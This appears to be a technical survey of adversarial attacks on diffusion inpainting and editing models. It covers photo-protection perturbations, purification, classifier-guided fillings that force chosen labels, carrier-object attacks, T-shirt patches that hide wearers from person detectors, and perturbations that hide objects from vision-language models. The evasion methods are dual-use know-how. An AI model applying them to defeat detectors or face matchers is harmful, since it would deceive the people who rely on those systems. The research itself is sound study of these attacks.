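Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, found a shortcut. In the edits that worried them, someone keeps a face and has the model paint a false scene around it, such as an arrest. The face is the context and the background is the hole. Ordinary diffusion models start with a rough outline and add detail later, but the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion reproduced the details of the face at the very first step, probably because its training rewarded copying the visible region. DiffusionGuard therefore attacks only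 that step. It makes the network's first noise prediction as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z,\,M,\,x+\delta)\big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to } |\delta_i|\le \tfrac{16}{255}$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise-predicting network. The average is again over masks, but over a narrower set of them. To make each mask, the program shrinks an outline of the face inwards by a random amount, since someone editing the photo may keep as little of the protected area as possible.

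The team tested it on 42 pictures with five masks and ten prompts each. One measure was CLIP directional similarity, which scores whether an edit changed the picture in the direction the prompt asked for. For the mask used in the search, the score fell from 24.40 without protection to 18.95 with DiffusionGuard and 21.17 with PhotoGuard. For four hand-drawn masks that the search had not used, it fell from 24.29 to 21.84 and 23.30. So DiffusionGuard lost more than half its effect when the mask changed, and PhotoGuard lost more than two-thirds. (PhotoGuard here is the version that pulls the output towards a target.)

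He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Structure Disruption*, also attack the first step, but for nearly the opposite reason. They say an inpainting model settles the contours of objects early and the details later, so an attack on the contours ruins everything that follows. The two teams may disagree because they looked at different parts of the picture, with Choi and colleagues describing the part that the model copies. He and colleagues target self-attention, the operation through which each patch of the image draws on the others. A patch's "query" determines which other patches it draws on, and the perturbation pushes these queries as far as possible from their normal values. AdvPaint, another 2025 method, also disturbs attention in inpainters.

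Using 100 pictures of objects and animals, He and colleagues measured how much edits of protected photos differed from edits of the originals. They used FID, a score that is higher when two sets of pictures differ more. Random noise gave an FID of 64.62, and their perturbation gave 179.21. With unfamiliar masks, the scores were 65.71 and 126.65, so the perturbation's advantage over random noise shrank by almost half.

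They also made perturbations using version 2 of Stable Diffusion's inpainter and tried them on version 1.5, which has the same architecture but different training. Measured by FID, the perturbations kept about three-quarters of their advantage. The protection transferred less well when measured by how closely the picture matched the prompt. It lowered that score from 28.79 to 25.06 on version 2, but only from 28.64 to 27.78 on version 1.5. The edits on version 1.5 changed but still more or less matched the prompt.

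*Anti-Inpainting* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the random noise. It attacks features throughout the network with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and randomly grows or shrinks the mask during the search. If the perturbation already pushes the features far from normal for one noise sample, the program draws another, so that it concentrates on samples where protection would otherwise fail. A face matcher compared the edited faces with the originals and found an average similarity of 0.491, lower than the 0.571 for DiffusionGuard and 0.674 for PhotoGuard. With a newer version of Stable Diffusion, the same perturbed pictures gave a score of 0.532, so most of the effect carried over.

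Making each edit five times and keeping the most successful result undid much of this effect, raising the similarity from 0.491 to 0.805. But on a second set of faces, keeping the best of twenty lowered it from 0.744 to 0.476. This drop is hard to explain if "most successful" meant keeping the person recognisable, so the selection may have favoured something else, such as a good match with the prompt. A perturbation that works on an average sample may not work on the one that someone picks.

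### Editors without a mask

Editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext use attention to bring content from the photograph into the new image. For each token of the new image, the network gives all the other tokens weights that add up to 1 and mixes in their content in those proportions.

Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first tried the obvious attack on Kontext, maximising the model's training error. It produced some blur and odd lighting, but the person stayed recognisable. Then they set the attention weights from the new image to the photograph to zero by hand, and the photograph's influence disappeared. Their method searches for a perturbation with a similar effect by minimising the average share of the new image's attention that goes to the photograph, concentrating on the earliest sampling steps and the network's early and middle blocks. At every step of the search, it draws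 a fresh noise sample and one of 60 editing instructions, so that the result doesn't depend on guessing the right instruction.

With a budget of 0.1 and the prompt "a photo of this person", the average similarity between the original face and the edited one fell from 0.79 to 0.12. A face detector still found a face in every output, so the editor had produced a believable portrait, but of a different person. The similarity was 0.07 when the prompt asked for an angry expression and 0.36 when it asked for the person to look in a mirror. The team repeated the test on Step1X-Edit, another editor of this type, and got similar results.

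Abdel Magid and colleagues argue that this approach pushes attention in the wrong direction. The attention weights add up to 1, so reducing attention to the photograph increases attention to the instruction and the new image, and the editor can keep working without the photo. An average over the whole picture is also unreliable when the person is small in the frame, because a method can score well by suppressing attention to the background. In one close-up, 92% of the tokens belonged mainly to the subject, compared with 31% in a full-length photo, where the face took up just 49 of 1,024 tokens.

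They did the reverse, increasing the attention that goes to the photograph. If $m_q$ is the share of token $q$'s attention in the new image that goes to the photograph, their method minimises the average of $(1-m_q)^2$ over all tokens in a few early blocks. The editor then tends to reproduce the photo instead of changing it. Another AI model, Qwen3-VL, judged how often edits succeeded at a budget of 12/255, where a successful edit had to carry out the instruction, preserve the person's identity and avoid major flaws.

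| Protection | Kontext, portraits | Kontext, full body | FIBO Edit, portraits | FIBO Edit, full body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Training-error attack | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| DeContext | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Copying as Defense | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

PhotoGuard's encoder attack had almost no effect on these editors. Copying as Defense did best in three of the four tests and cut the average from 81.4% to 24.0%. But the copies can't have been very good, because a faithful copy of a portrait would score close to 1 on face similarity, and the outputs on Kontext averaged 0.33. Abdel Magid and colleagues also call the copies lossy.

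They also ran their own method in reverse, minimising attention to the photograph in the same early blocks, and edits still succeeded 80.7% of the time. This is strong evidence about those blocks, but DeContext works on later ones and clearly affected Kontext.

Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, offer another way to interfere. Suppose a token that will become part of the left eye gives most of its attention to the left eye in the photograph. It can then copy the right detail. If it spreads the same attention evenly over the whole photo, it gets a mixture of everything. VETO measures this spread with entropy,

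$$H=-\sum_{i}\sum_{j}A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$. It maximises the sum of two such terms, one for attention from the new image to the photograph and one for the other direction. These terms also grow when the total amount of attention between the two rises, so like Copying as Defense, and unlike DeContext, VETO doesn't try to make the editor ignore the photo.

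With a budget of only 4/255, VETO cut the success rate of edits on FLUX.2, an editor with 32 billion parameters, from 81% to 3.33% over 300 editing tasks, as judged by Google's Gemini. Human raters also favoured VETO over PhotoGuard, DeContext and another encoder attack. When Grebe and colleagues replaced VETO's entropy terms with one that reduced attention to the photo, the success rate of edits rose by 5 percentage points on FLUX.2 and by 19 on FIBO Edit. Reducing attention was therefore less effective, but it still stopped most edits on FLUX.2.

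VETO also has the strongest transfer results, though only within one model family. Its perturbations, made on a compressed version of FLUX.2 and reused unchanged, cut the success rate of edits from between 67% and 77% to 6.00% on the full-precision model, 1.33% on a version fine-tuned for a painting style and 4.33% on the much smaller Klein. Covering FIBO Edit as well required including it in the search and raising the perturbation budget to 12/255, which reduced success to 1.67% on FLUX.2 and 7.67% on FIBO Edit. An attacker who knows which open model a system is built on may therefore not need the exact copy it runs. There is no comparable evidence for closed models.

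### Spoiling a picture or choosing it

Most of these methods succeed if the output is wrong in any way, because any failed edit protects the owner. Markpainting and the compute-intensive version of PhotoGuard have the much narrower goal of making the model produce one particular picture. Copying as Defense also has a specific target, which is always the input photo.

To make a face matcher miss a person, an attacker only needs the model to produce some other convincing face, which DeContext achieves. To be accepted as a specific other person, the attacker has to control which face appears. Khachaturov and colleagues measured that kind of control on inpainters from 2018 to 2020. The teams working on diffusion and flow models measured failed edits and lost resemblance, not how close the output came to a chosen picture. The low success rates they report for edits are good evidence that an attacker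 can disrupt a current model, but weak evidence that an attacker can control what it paints.

A spoiled picture may also be easy to spot. DiffusionGuard often produced results with almost no recognisable content, which a person would reject at a glance, although an automatic pipeline might pass them on.

### What processing and purification remove

A photo rarely reaches a model exactly as its owner saved it. VETO's perturbation at 4/255 lost much of its strength after cropping or JPEG compression. Grebe and colleagues recovered some of it by doubling the perturbation budget and averaging over random transformations during the search, as markpainting does with masks. Edits to protected photos then succeeded at 3% of the rate for unprotected photos when the files were unprocessed, and at 31% on average after cropping, resizing, rotation or compression. The rate rose to 55% after compression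 followed by resizing, which approximates what social media sites do to uploads. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test their method against any processing.

Someone who suspects a perturbation can also purify the picture by regenerating it with another model to remove the changes. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, found an effective way to do this after noticing that earlier studies had attacked only diffusion models that compress pictures first. They ran the same kind of attack on models that work directly on pixels. With perturbations of 16/255, the FID of edits (higher is worse) rose from 45 to 226 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 186 to 188 for the first stage of DeepFloyd IF, a pixel-based model.

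Xue and Chen blame the encoder, which can turn a small change in the pixels into one up to ten times larger in the compressed version. A pixel-based diffusion model has no such encoder, and it is trained to remove noise of every strength. Working on pixels isn't enough by itself, since markpainting steered inpainters that had no diffusion encoder either, so the training on noise probably matters too. RePaint, which fills holes with a pixel-based diffusion model, might therefore be hard to steer in this way, but Xue and Chen tested the editing of whole pictures, not hole-filling.

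Purifying a protected photo means adding a little noise to it and letting DeepFloyd IF remove the noise. For one widely used protection, AdvDM, the FID of later edits was 166 without protection and 297 with it. JPEG compression left it at 296, while purification lowered it to 161. Two years later, Grebe and colleagues still found another purifier, GrIDPure, much harder for protections to withstand than ordinary processing. A service that purified every upload before completing it would presumably remove many malicious perturbations along with the protective ones, but it would have to regenerate every photo it handles.

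### Does the recogniser then get it wrong?

Several of these studies ran a recognition model on the output, but only to measure the results. Researchers used face matchers in the work on DeContext and Anti-Inpainting to measure how much of the person's likeness remained, while Gemini and Qwen3-VL were used to judge whether edits had succeeded. In each case, the researchers relied on the model to recognise the picture correctly.

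DeContext comes closest to a full chain, in which the owner alters the photograph, the editor paints a different person, and the face matcher gives a low similarity score. The low score is correct, because the output does show a different person. The error is in the completion, and the owner caused it on purpose. Shen and colleagues also report a drop of over 70% in face recognition accuracy, but that figure appears to be based on similarity scores rather than on decisions to accept or reject a match.

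An experiment could perturb the visible pixels to make the recogniser give a chosen answer, whereas markpainting aims for a chosen picture. This experiment would need a control that the protection studies had no reason to include, because the perturbed pixels stay in the completed picture and might fool the recogniser directly. Researchers could check by pasting the filling from the unperturbed photo into the perturbed one. If the recogniser still gives the wrong answer, the inpainter contributed little to the error.

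The nearest tests of recognition after such an attack come from other kinds of image processing. Super-resolution models resemble inpainters in that they enlarge a small picture and supply the missing detail, but they receive some information about every part of the scene. Attacks on super-resolution reduced the accuracy of house-number recognition to as low as 25.02%. In tests of attacks on image compression, classification stayed accurate but object detection got worse. A classifier can often label a picture from its general appearance, whereas a detector must also locate each object, so damage that doesn't affect a classifier may still mislead a detector.

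## Steering the sampling towards a chosen class

Someone who runs the completion model doesn't need to tamper with the visible pixels. They can leave the photograph alone and nudge each sampling step towards fillings that the recogniser will assign to the class they want. In symbols, they want to draw a picture from

$$p\Big(x \;\Big|\; \arg\max_{k} f(k\mid x)=y,\;\; (1-M)\odot x=(1-M)\odot x^{*}\Big)$$

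Here $x^*$ is the original photograph, $f(k\mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives class $k$, and $y$ is the chosen class. One condition requires the classifier's answer to be $y$, and the other keeps every pixel outside the mask unchanged. Among the pictures that meet both, the sampler should favour those that look like real photographs.

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, wrote the problem in this form to explain classifiers, not to attack them. If a classifier labels a bird "jay", a counterfactual explanation is an altered picture of the same bird that it labels "bulbul". The difference between the two pictures shows what the label depends on. Earlier methods altered the whole picture at once. In one case, the head, feathers, branch and even the copyright caption changed, so it was nearly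 impossible to tell which change had mattered. Their method, Region-constrained Counterfactual Schrödinger Bridges (RCSB), avoids this by restricting the changes to one region, which turns the task into inpainting.

### Why the plain gradient fails

Classifier guidance rests on Bayes' rule, which splits the direction of each sampling step into two parts:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log f(y\mid x_t)$$

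The diffusion model supplies $\nabla\log p(x_t)$, which points from the current noisy image towards more natural ones. The classifier supplies $\nabla\log f(y\mid x_t)$, which points towards images that the classifier would more confidently assign to class $y$. Bayes' rule gives a guidance scale $s$ of 1, and a larger value pushes the image harder towards the class.

In ordinary image generation, the classifier in this formula is a helper trained on noisy pictures. An explanation or an attack needs the gradient of the recogniser itself, which has usually been trained only on clean photographs. Sobieski and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a zebra in which the mask covers the whole animal. The filling has to make ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, label the picture "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. For much of the sampling, the hole contains mostly noise, and ResNet-50's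 gradient on noise carries little information about horses. When the researchers used it anyway, the filling looked unrealistic and showed hardly any sign of the requested class.

RCSB uses the inpainter I²SB, which learned from pairs of masked and complete pictures. This choice helps a little because I²SB starts with noise only in the hole, so the classifier receives the rest of the picture without noise at every step. The researchers then made four changes to the guidance, and each one lowered the measured difference between the altered pictures and real ones.

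The most important change is to give the classifier a denoised estimate instead of the noisy image. Tweedie's formula, an old result from statistics, gives the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind a noisy one:

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t)=x_t+\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$$

This average is blurry early in the process, but it is much closer to a photograph than $x_t$ is. The guidance then uses $\nabla_{x_t}\log f(y\mid \hat{x}_0(x_t))$, which requires backpropagating through the inpainting network as well as the classifier. With this change, something shaped like a horse appeared in the hole.

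Parts of the horse were still missing, and the size of the gradient jumped around from step to step. RCSB smooths it with Adam, a rule from neural network training that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. That filled in the missing parts but made the step size hard to set. The usual scale of 1 now produced extreme artefacts, and the researchers had to go down to about 0.01. They solved this by recording the length of the first smoothed gradient and dividing every later one by it:

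$$\bar{x}_t=x_t+s\,\frac{\bar{g}_t}{\lVert \bar{g}_{\text{first}}\rVert}$$

Guidance therefore always begins with a gradient of length 1, and later gradients keep their size relative to it.

The last change is to start from an intermediate step. The main tests use $\tau=0.6$, so each pixel in the hole begins as 40% original picture and 60% noise. The result keeps more of the original's layout, and the alterations are subtler. Starting this way also gives the model access to the hidden content, which ordinary completion rules out. An attacker can do this because they start with the whole picture, unlike someone repairing a photograph with a real hole in it.

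### Choosing where to put the hole

RCSB can also choose the mask. It uses an attribution method, Integrated Gradients, to score each pixel by its contribution to the classifier's current answer. The highest-scoring pixels tend to be scattered, so it divides the picture into small squares, adds up the absolute scores in each, and takes the squares with the highest totals until they cover a set share of the picture. In a photograph of a squirrel, RCSB placed a mask covering 5% of the picture over the animal's head.

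To measure realism, Sobieski and colleagues used FID (short for Fréchet inception distance), the score from the photo-protection tests. A recognition network called InceptionV3 converts every picture in two sets into a list of features, and FID compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

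A score of 0 means the two sets have the same average and spread. Here the real set is the unaltered photographs, so the unchanged pixels outside the mask make the scores look better than they would for wholly generated pictures.

The tests used three pairs of animals, with about 2,000 photographs per pair, and changed each animal in a pair into the other. The flip rate is the share of pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to the chosen class afterwards. The guidance strength and starting step differ somewhat between rows.

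| Mask | Zebra/sorrel: flip rate | FID | Cheetah/cougar: flip rate | FID | Egyptian/Persian cat: flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 10% of picture | 94.7% | 8.0 | 100.0% | 17.2 | 100.0% | 23.0 |
| Attribution, 20% | 97.4% | 9.5 | 99.9% | 23.4 | 100.0% | 31.3 |
| Attribution, 30% | 99.7% | 13.0 | 100.0% | 30.2 | 100.0% | 41.1 |
| Random shapes, 10–20% | 87.6% | 6.7 | 96.6% | 9.0 | 96.9% | 12.4 |
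| Random shapes, 20–30% | 92.2% | 7.8 | 99.6% | 11.6 | 99.3% | 17.7 |
| Outline of the animal | 98.9% | 32.8 | 99.4% | 37.2 | 99.2% | 52.0 |

On the zebra task, the earlier method with the highest flip rate, 88.0%, had an FID of 84.2. The most realistic earlier method had an FID of 33.1 but a flip rate of only 57.8%.

A well-placed mask helps most on the zebra task, but even a randomly placed one was enough in at least seven out of eight cases. Random masks also have the lowest FID, but this doesn't mean their fillings are the best, because the masks often missed the parts that mattered to the classifier and RCSB then left much of the region unchanged.

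The special inpainter matters more for the look of the picture than for the label. When the researchers added their guidance to RePaint, the zebra flip rate was 99.3%, but the FID rose to 63.8. The FID comparison is a bit unfair to RePaint, because its score comes from about 400 pictures and FID is sensitive to sample size. RePaint also needed 24 times as many network evaluations. An attacker could therefore probably use any available diffusion inpainter, but with less realistic pictures and more computing time.

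The attack achieved these rates with white-box access to ResNet-50, on photographs from the model's own training set that it had classified correctly, and between classes of animals that resemble each other. We can't infer from them how often a hole in a street scene could be filled to produce an arbitrary class, or whether a different classifier would assign the same new label.

### What a person sees in the filling

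Suppose the sampler has replaced a zebra with a convincing horse. Shown next to the original photograph, the new picture is an explanation, because a viewer can compare the two. Submitted alone to a wildlife survey, it causes a completion error. If the filling still looks like a zebra but ResNet-50 classifies the picture as "sorrel", the result is a recognition error. The sampling problem allows all three outcomes because it specifies the classifier's output but not what a person would see.

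An image edit that helps explain a classifier's decision can also cause a recognition error. Sobieski and colleagues got ResNet-50 to change its answer from cat to tiger by repainting only the paws, or only the snout, in a tiger's colours. Most people would presumably still see a cat, so the new label is wrong, but the edit also shows which parts of the image can change the classifier's answer.

Flip rate and FID can't separate these cases. An ordinary adversarial perturbation inside the hole would flip the label and barely change the picture, so it would probably score well on both. Telling the cases apart requires asking people what the pictures show.

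The type of classifier makes a big difference. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, worked with classifiers trained to withstand the worst small perturbation of each training picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Following an ordinary classifier's gradient may add nothing that a person would notice. A robust classifier needs a visible change, and following its gradient draws recognisable features of the class. Santurkar and colleagues could even fill holes this way without any generative model, by minimising

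$$L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert (x-x')\odot(1-M)\big\rVert_2$$

over the whole picture $x'$, where $y$ is the true class. The second term discourages changes to the context but doesn't forbid them. Many of the fillings looked very similar to the originals, and the ones that didn't still tended to be plausible.

They used the true class because they wanted to restore the picture. With a false class, the same procedure should paint in visible features of that class, much as their related method put stripes on horses. This suggests that making a recogniser robust won't stop someone from steering a completion, but would force them to paint something that looks like the chosen class. The error would then be in the completion instead of the recognition.

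Timing probably matters too. Sobieski and colleagues gave the classifier less weight near the end of sampling, when the model adds fine detail, partly to avoid adversarial changes. They also chose an inpainter trained on the same pictures as ResNet-50, because a model trained on billions of other images might draw things that were not in those pictures, and ResNet-50's output would then explain little. An attacker has no reason to take either precaution.

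### AdvDiff and NatADiff

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogue eighteen papers on diffusion-based attacks against image classifiers, and list guidance of a frozen model as one of six ways to use diffusion in an attack. An influential early version is Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, which generates whole new pictures, with no mask and no context to preserve. The diffusion model draws a requested class, such as a mushroom, and after each step the program adds a small push from the target classifier towards a different class $y_a$:

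$$x^{*}_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$$

When the picture is finished, the program uses the classifier's gradient on it to adjust the starting noise, then runs the process again. For ImageNet classes, it does this five times in all. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.8% of the results. The FID was 16.2, compared with 12.3 for the same diffusion model without the attack. Dai and colleagues also had the noise problem, as the guidance had little effect in the early steps because the classifier couldn't classify such noisy images.

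The attack didn't transfer well to other models. Pictures generated using ResNet-50 fooled the larger ResNet-152 in 20.5% of cases, Inception v3 in 14.9% and a vision transformer in 17.8%. A version that aimed for any wrong class, rather than a chosen one, raised these rates to 52.0%, 42.7% and 36.0%, but it also raised FID to 22.8.

Dai and colleagues point out that a test can overcount successful attacks. If the program is meant to generate a mushroom but the push towards another class is too strong, the picture may show the other class instead. The classifier then labels the picture correctly, but the test counts it as a successful attack. The researchers call these pictures "flipped-label" examples and often found them in older attacks that used a different type of generator.

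According to Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, *NatADiff* (2025) steers the sampling towards the overlap between the true class and the target, so that the picture contains features of both, which helps the attack transfer. When they adapted it to FLUX and asked it for particular objects, the target's features often appeared on the object itself. For example, a teapot took on features of a ladybird, a ram or an ambulance, depending on the target.

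With stronger guidance, the adapted version made ResNet-50 predict the chosen class 98.83% of the time. But a segmentation model could find the requested object in both the attacked picture and its unattacked counterpart in only 51% of pairs. The adaptation may be partly responsible, because at the standard strength the object was already missing from 26% of the pictures generated without any attack.

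### The carrier attack

The method that Jiang and colleagues published in September 2026 paints a second object, the carrier, into the background. For example, it might add a minivan in the distance to a photograph of a dog, and much of the adversarial change then falls on the minivan instead of the dog.

The experiments pair each of 20 subjects, including pets, toys and a teapot, with 30 target classes, for 600 combinations. A small set of add-on weights, trained separately for each subject, lets FLUX.1 Kontext draw that particular dog or teapot. The mask covers everything except the subject. The prompt specifies exactly one carrier in the distant background, slightly blurred but with visible edges, and rules out another copy of the subject.

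The choice of carrier depends on the target. If the target is "ambulance", a non-target carrier is a minivan, a hybrid carrier is a minivan with some features of an ambulance, and a target carrier is an actual ambulance. FLUX didn't always paint what the prompt described, so ResNet-50 checked each background. If the carrier's class wasn't among its top ten predictions, a vision-language model inspected the picture and could rewrite the prompt. If all of a limited number of attempts failed, the program kept the best one. Inpainting was especially unreliable for hybrid carriers and often produced a plain minivan.

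Guidance works much as it does in RCSB. At each guided step, the program estimates the clean picture, measures how far ResNet-50 is from the target answer, and computes the gradient $g$ of that loss. To save computation, it doesn't trace the gradient through the main FLUX network. It then rescales the whole gradient so that its root mean square is 1, and adds it to the direction $v$ that the flow model predicts:

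$$v^{\text{adv}}=v+\lambda\sigma_t\,\sqrt{n}\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Here $n$ is the number of values in the gradient, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and $\lambda$ is the guidance strength. Flow sampling runs against $v$, so adding the gradient of the loss lowers the loss. The rescaling makes the total size of the push independent of the original gradient's size, so a larger share for one region leaves less for the others.

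Split the gradient into parts for the subject, the carrier and the rest of the picture. The parts don't overlap, so their squared lengths add up, and the push on the subject has length

$$\lVert\delta_S\rVert=\lambda\sigma_t\sqrt{n}\;\frac{\lVert g_S\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert g_S\rVert^2+\lVert g_C\rVert^2+\lVert g_R\rVert^2}}$$

If the gradient has length 3 on the subject and 4 on the rest, its total length without a carrier is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, and the subject receives 3/5 of the push. Adding a carrier with a gradient of length 12 raises the total to $\sqrt{9+16+144}=13$ and reduces the subject's share to 3/13. The attacker could then multiply $\lambda$ by up to 2.6 without pushing the subject harder than before.

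Jiang and colleagues prove that this reduction happens whenever the carrier's gradient isn't zero. The proof assumes that the other two gradients stay the same, which won't be exactly true, since adding a minivan changes the picture. The mathematics also doesn't require an object, because extra gradient anywhere outside the subject would have the same effect. An attacker can always protect the subject by lowering $\lambda$, so the important test is whether the attack still works when the subject changes less.

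### Three ways to run it

The three variants combine painting and guidance differently. The composite variant generates a background with a carrier, pastes the subject on top, adds some noise to the picture and then removes it with guidance. The pasted subject sometimes covers the carrier, as in one example where a cat hides most of a coffee mug. The clean-inpainting variant fills in the background around the subject without guidance, then adds noise and removes it with guidance in the same way. Both apply the guidance to the whole picture, so the subject's pixels can change.

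The joint variant guides the inpainting itself, using the classifier's gradient in the last 15 of 50 sampling steps. After every step, the program merges in the original image, as RePaint does, which keeps pulling the subject back to its original appearance. Of the three variants, only this one attempts the problem at the start of the section, where everything outside the mask stays fixed, although the autoencoder can still alter the subject slightly.

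The table shows the share of pictures for which ResNet-50's top answer was the target, and the average share for which five other classifiers had the target among their top five answers. It also shows how similar the subject looked before and after, as measured by DINOv3, a network that compares images (1 means identical).

| Variant | Carrier | ResNet-50, top answer | Other classifiers, top five | Subject similarity |
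|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carrier | None | 93.3% | 2.2% | 0.953 |
| Composite | Non-target | 96.5% | 7.2% | 0.986 |
| Composite | Target | 98.0% | 34.2% | 0.985 |
| Clean inpainting | Non-target | 95.0% | 3.0% | 0.980 |
| Clean inpainting | Target | 99.7% | 52.1% | 0.981 |
| Joint | Non-target | 29.7% | 5.1% | 0.996 |
| Joint | Target | 74.2% | 55.1% | 0.996 |

The joint variant preserves the subject best, and with a non-target carrier it is by far the weakest attack. One likely reason is that part of the rescaled gradient, whose total size is fixed, still falls on the subject, and the merging step discards that part, while the other variants keep it. The joint variant also omits the factor $\sigma_t$ from its guidance formula, which confounds the comparison.

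Jiang and colleagues make their case for subject preservation with an attack at ten times the guidance strength. With target carriers, the composite and clean-inpainting variants both reached 100% success, as did the attack without a carrier. Subject similarity was 0.935 for the composite variant and 0.981 for clean inpainting, but only 0.793 without a carrier. The gap is large, but an attacker without a carrier would hardly need the higher strength, since the lower one already achieved 93.3% success with a similarity of 0.953. The clean-inpainting similarity is 0.9809 at both strengths, even though the overlap between the subject's outlines before and after fell from 0.993 to 0.970, so the repeated figure may be a copying mistake.

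To see how much the carrier contributed, the researchers painted over it in white in the composite pictures. Of 1,130 successful attacks, 597 then failed. ResNet-50 still chose the target class in the other 47%, so enough of the adversarial change must have been outside the carrier, possibly on the subject. A white rectangle can itself change a classifier's answer, so the loss of the carrier may not explain all 597 failures. Whitening a patch of the same size elsewhere in the background would have been a useful comparison.

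### How much of the transfer is an attack?

The high transfer rates for target carriers need correcting because these pictures contain the target object, as the prompt specified. A classifier that labels a picture of a dog in front of an ambulance as "ambulance" hasn't made much of a mistake.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the five other classifiers on the pictures before applying any guidance. Averaged over the three variants, the target was among the top five predictions for 36% of the pictures with target carriers before the attack and 47% after it. So the prompt accounts for about three-quarters of the transfer, and the gradient added about 11 percentage points. For non-target carriers, the average rose from 1.3% to 5.1%.

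Jiang and colleagues tried to deal with this by recalculating success rates using only pictures where the target wasn't in the classifier's top five beforehand. ResNet-50's rates hardly changed for the composite and clean-inpainting variants. But pictures with a target carrier still have an ambulance in the background, even if the classifier didn't rank it highly. The non-target results are better evidence of recognition errors, and in them the attack works very well on the classifier that supplied the gradient but seldom on any other.

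In the human study, three people looked at each of 5,400 attacked pictures and chose its main subject from four labels: the real subject, the target and two unrelated classes. By majority vote, they chose the real subject for all but two pictures. This shows convincingly that the pictures kept their main subject, but it doesn't rule out that the target also appears in them, because the annotators weren't asked whether it did.

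An attacker who wants a false answer from an unknown classifier can achieve most of what the attack does by writing "an ambulance in the background" in the prompt, with no gradients and no access to any classifier. The result is a completion error if the system treats the picture as a record of the scene. Gradients are more useful when the attacker has the recogniser's weights and wants a picture in which a person wouldn't find the target. They would also work with other recognisers. For example, an attacker could use a face matcher's gradients to steer the filling towards an identity.

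### Patches on clothing and objects hidden in plain sight

Diffusion models can also generate adversarial patterns to print and wear. In *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) designed T-shirt patches that make person detectors miss the wearer. Their program converts an ordinary picture into a half-noised version, then adjusts that version, within a fixed limit, so that the resulting patch lowers the detector's confidence when pasted onto people in training photographs. They used 25 denoising steps instead of 50 because starting from full noise often made the picture lose its meaning. A mask sets the patch's shape and keeps its surroundings from affecting the design.

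Wang and colleagues report that their natural-looking patches work about as well as the best conspicuous ones. They also printed nine designs and collected 1,131 photographs of people wearing them indoors and outdoors. The diffusion model generated the designs before the photographs were taken, so no part of the photographs themselves was filled in. The result is a recognition error, since anyone looking at the photographs can see a person in a patterned T-shirt.

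Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, try to make a vision-language model overlook an object that people can still see. Inpainting background over the object would hide it from people too. Their attack leaves the scene in place and, with white-box access, perturbs the pixels until the model's internal features for the object resemble those of the background. One part of the loss matches the average and spread of the two sets of features, another pulls each of the object's features towards a mixture of background features, and a third keeps the background's own features as they were.

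On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the object disappeared from three models' captions in 92% to 98% of cases. Masking the object worked every time, but the captions then tended to mention something that wasn't in the picture. For one picture of chickens by a fence, the models described dogs or cows after the researchers blurred or masked the birds. Guesmi and Shafique define a hallucination rate as the share of objects in the new caption that weren't in the old one and that a separate detector can't find in the picture. They report 45% to 59% for masking and 14% to 19% for their own method.

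Those hallucination figures look doubtful. In 23 of the 24 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the reported rate is exactly 1 minus another score, the share of objects from the old caption that also appear in the new one. The definitions don't require the two to add up to 1. The concealment rates don't have this problem, but they were obtained with a perturbation budget of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about three times the 16/255 common in photo protection, although the reported similarity between the original and altered pictures is high.

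## Filling in faces to defeat identity matching

An attacker can steer a completion towards a specific person as well as towards a class. Face matchers compare embeddings rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes, because they must handle people who weren't in their training data.

### How a matcher compares two faces

The embedding that a matcher computes for a face is usually a few hundred numbers long. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the matcher calculates their cosine similarity,

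$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In verification, the question is whether two photographs show the same person, and the matcher reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. In identification, it compares one photograph with a gallery of known faces and ranks them by similarity.

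Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. Anna's passport photo gives (2, 1, 2) and her selfie gives (2, 2, 1). Both have length 3, and their dot product is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so their similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. Ben's photo gives (1, 2, −2), also of length 3. Its dot product with Anna's passport photo is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so their similarity is 0. With a threshold of 0.41, Anna's selfie matches her passport photo and Ben's photo doesn't.

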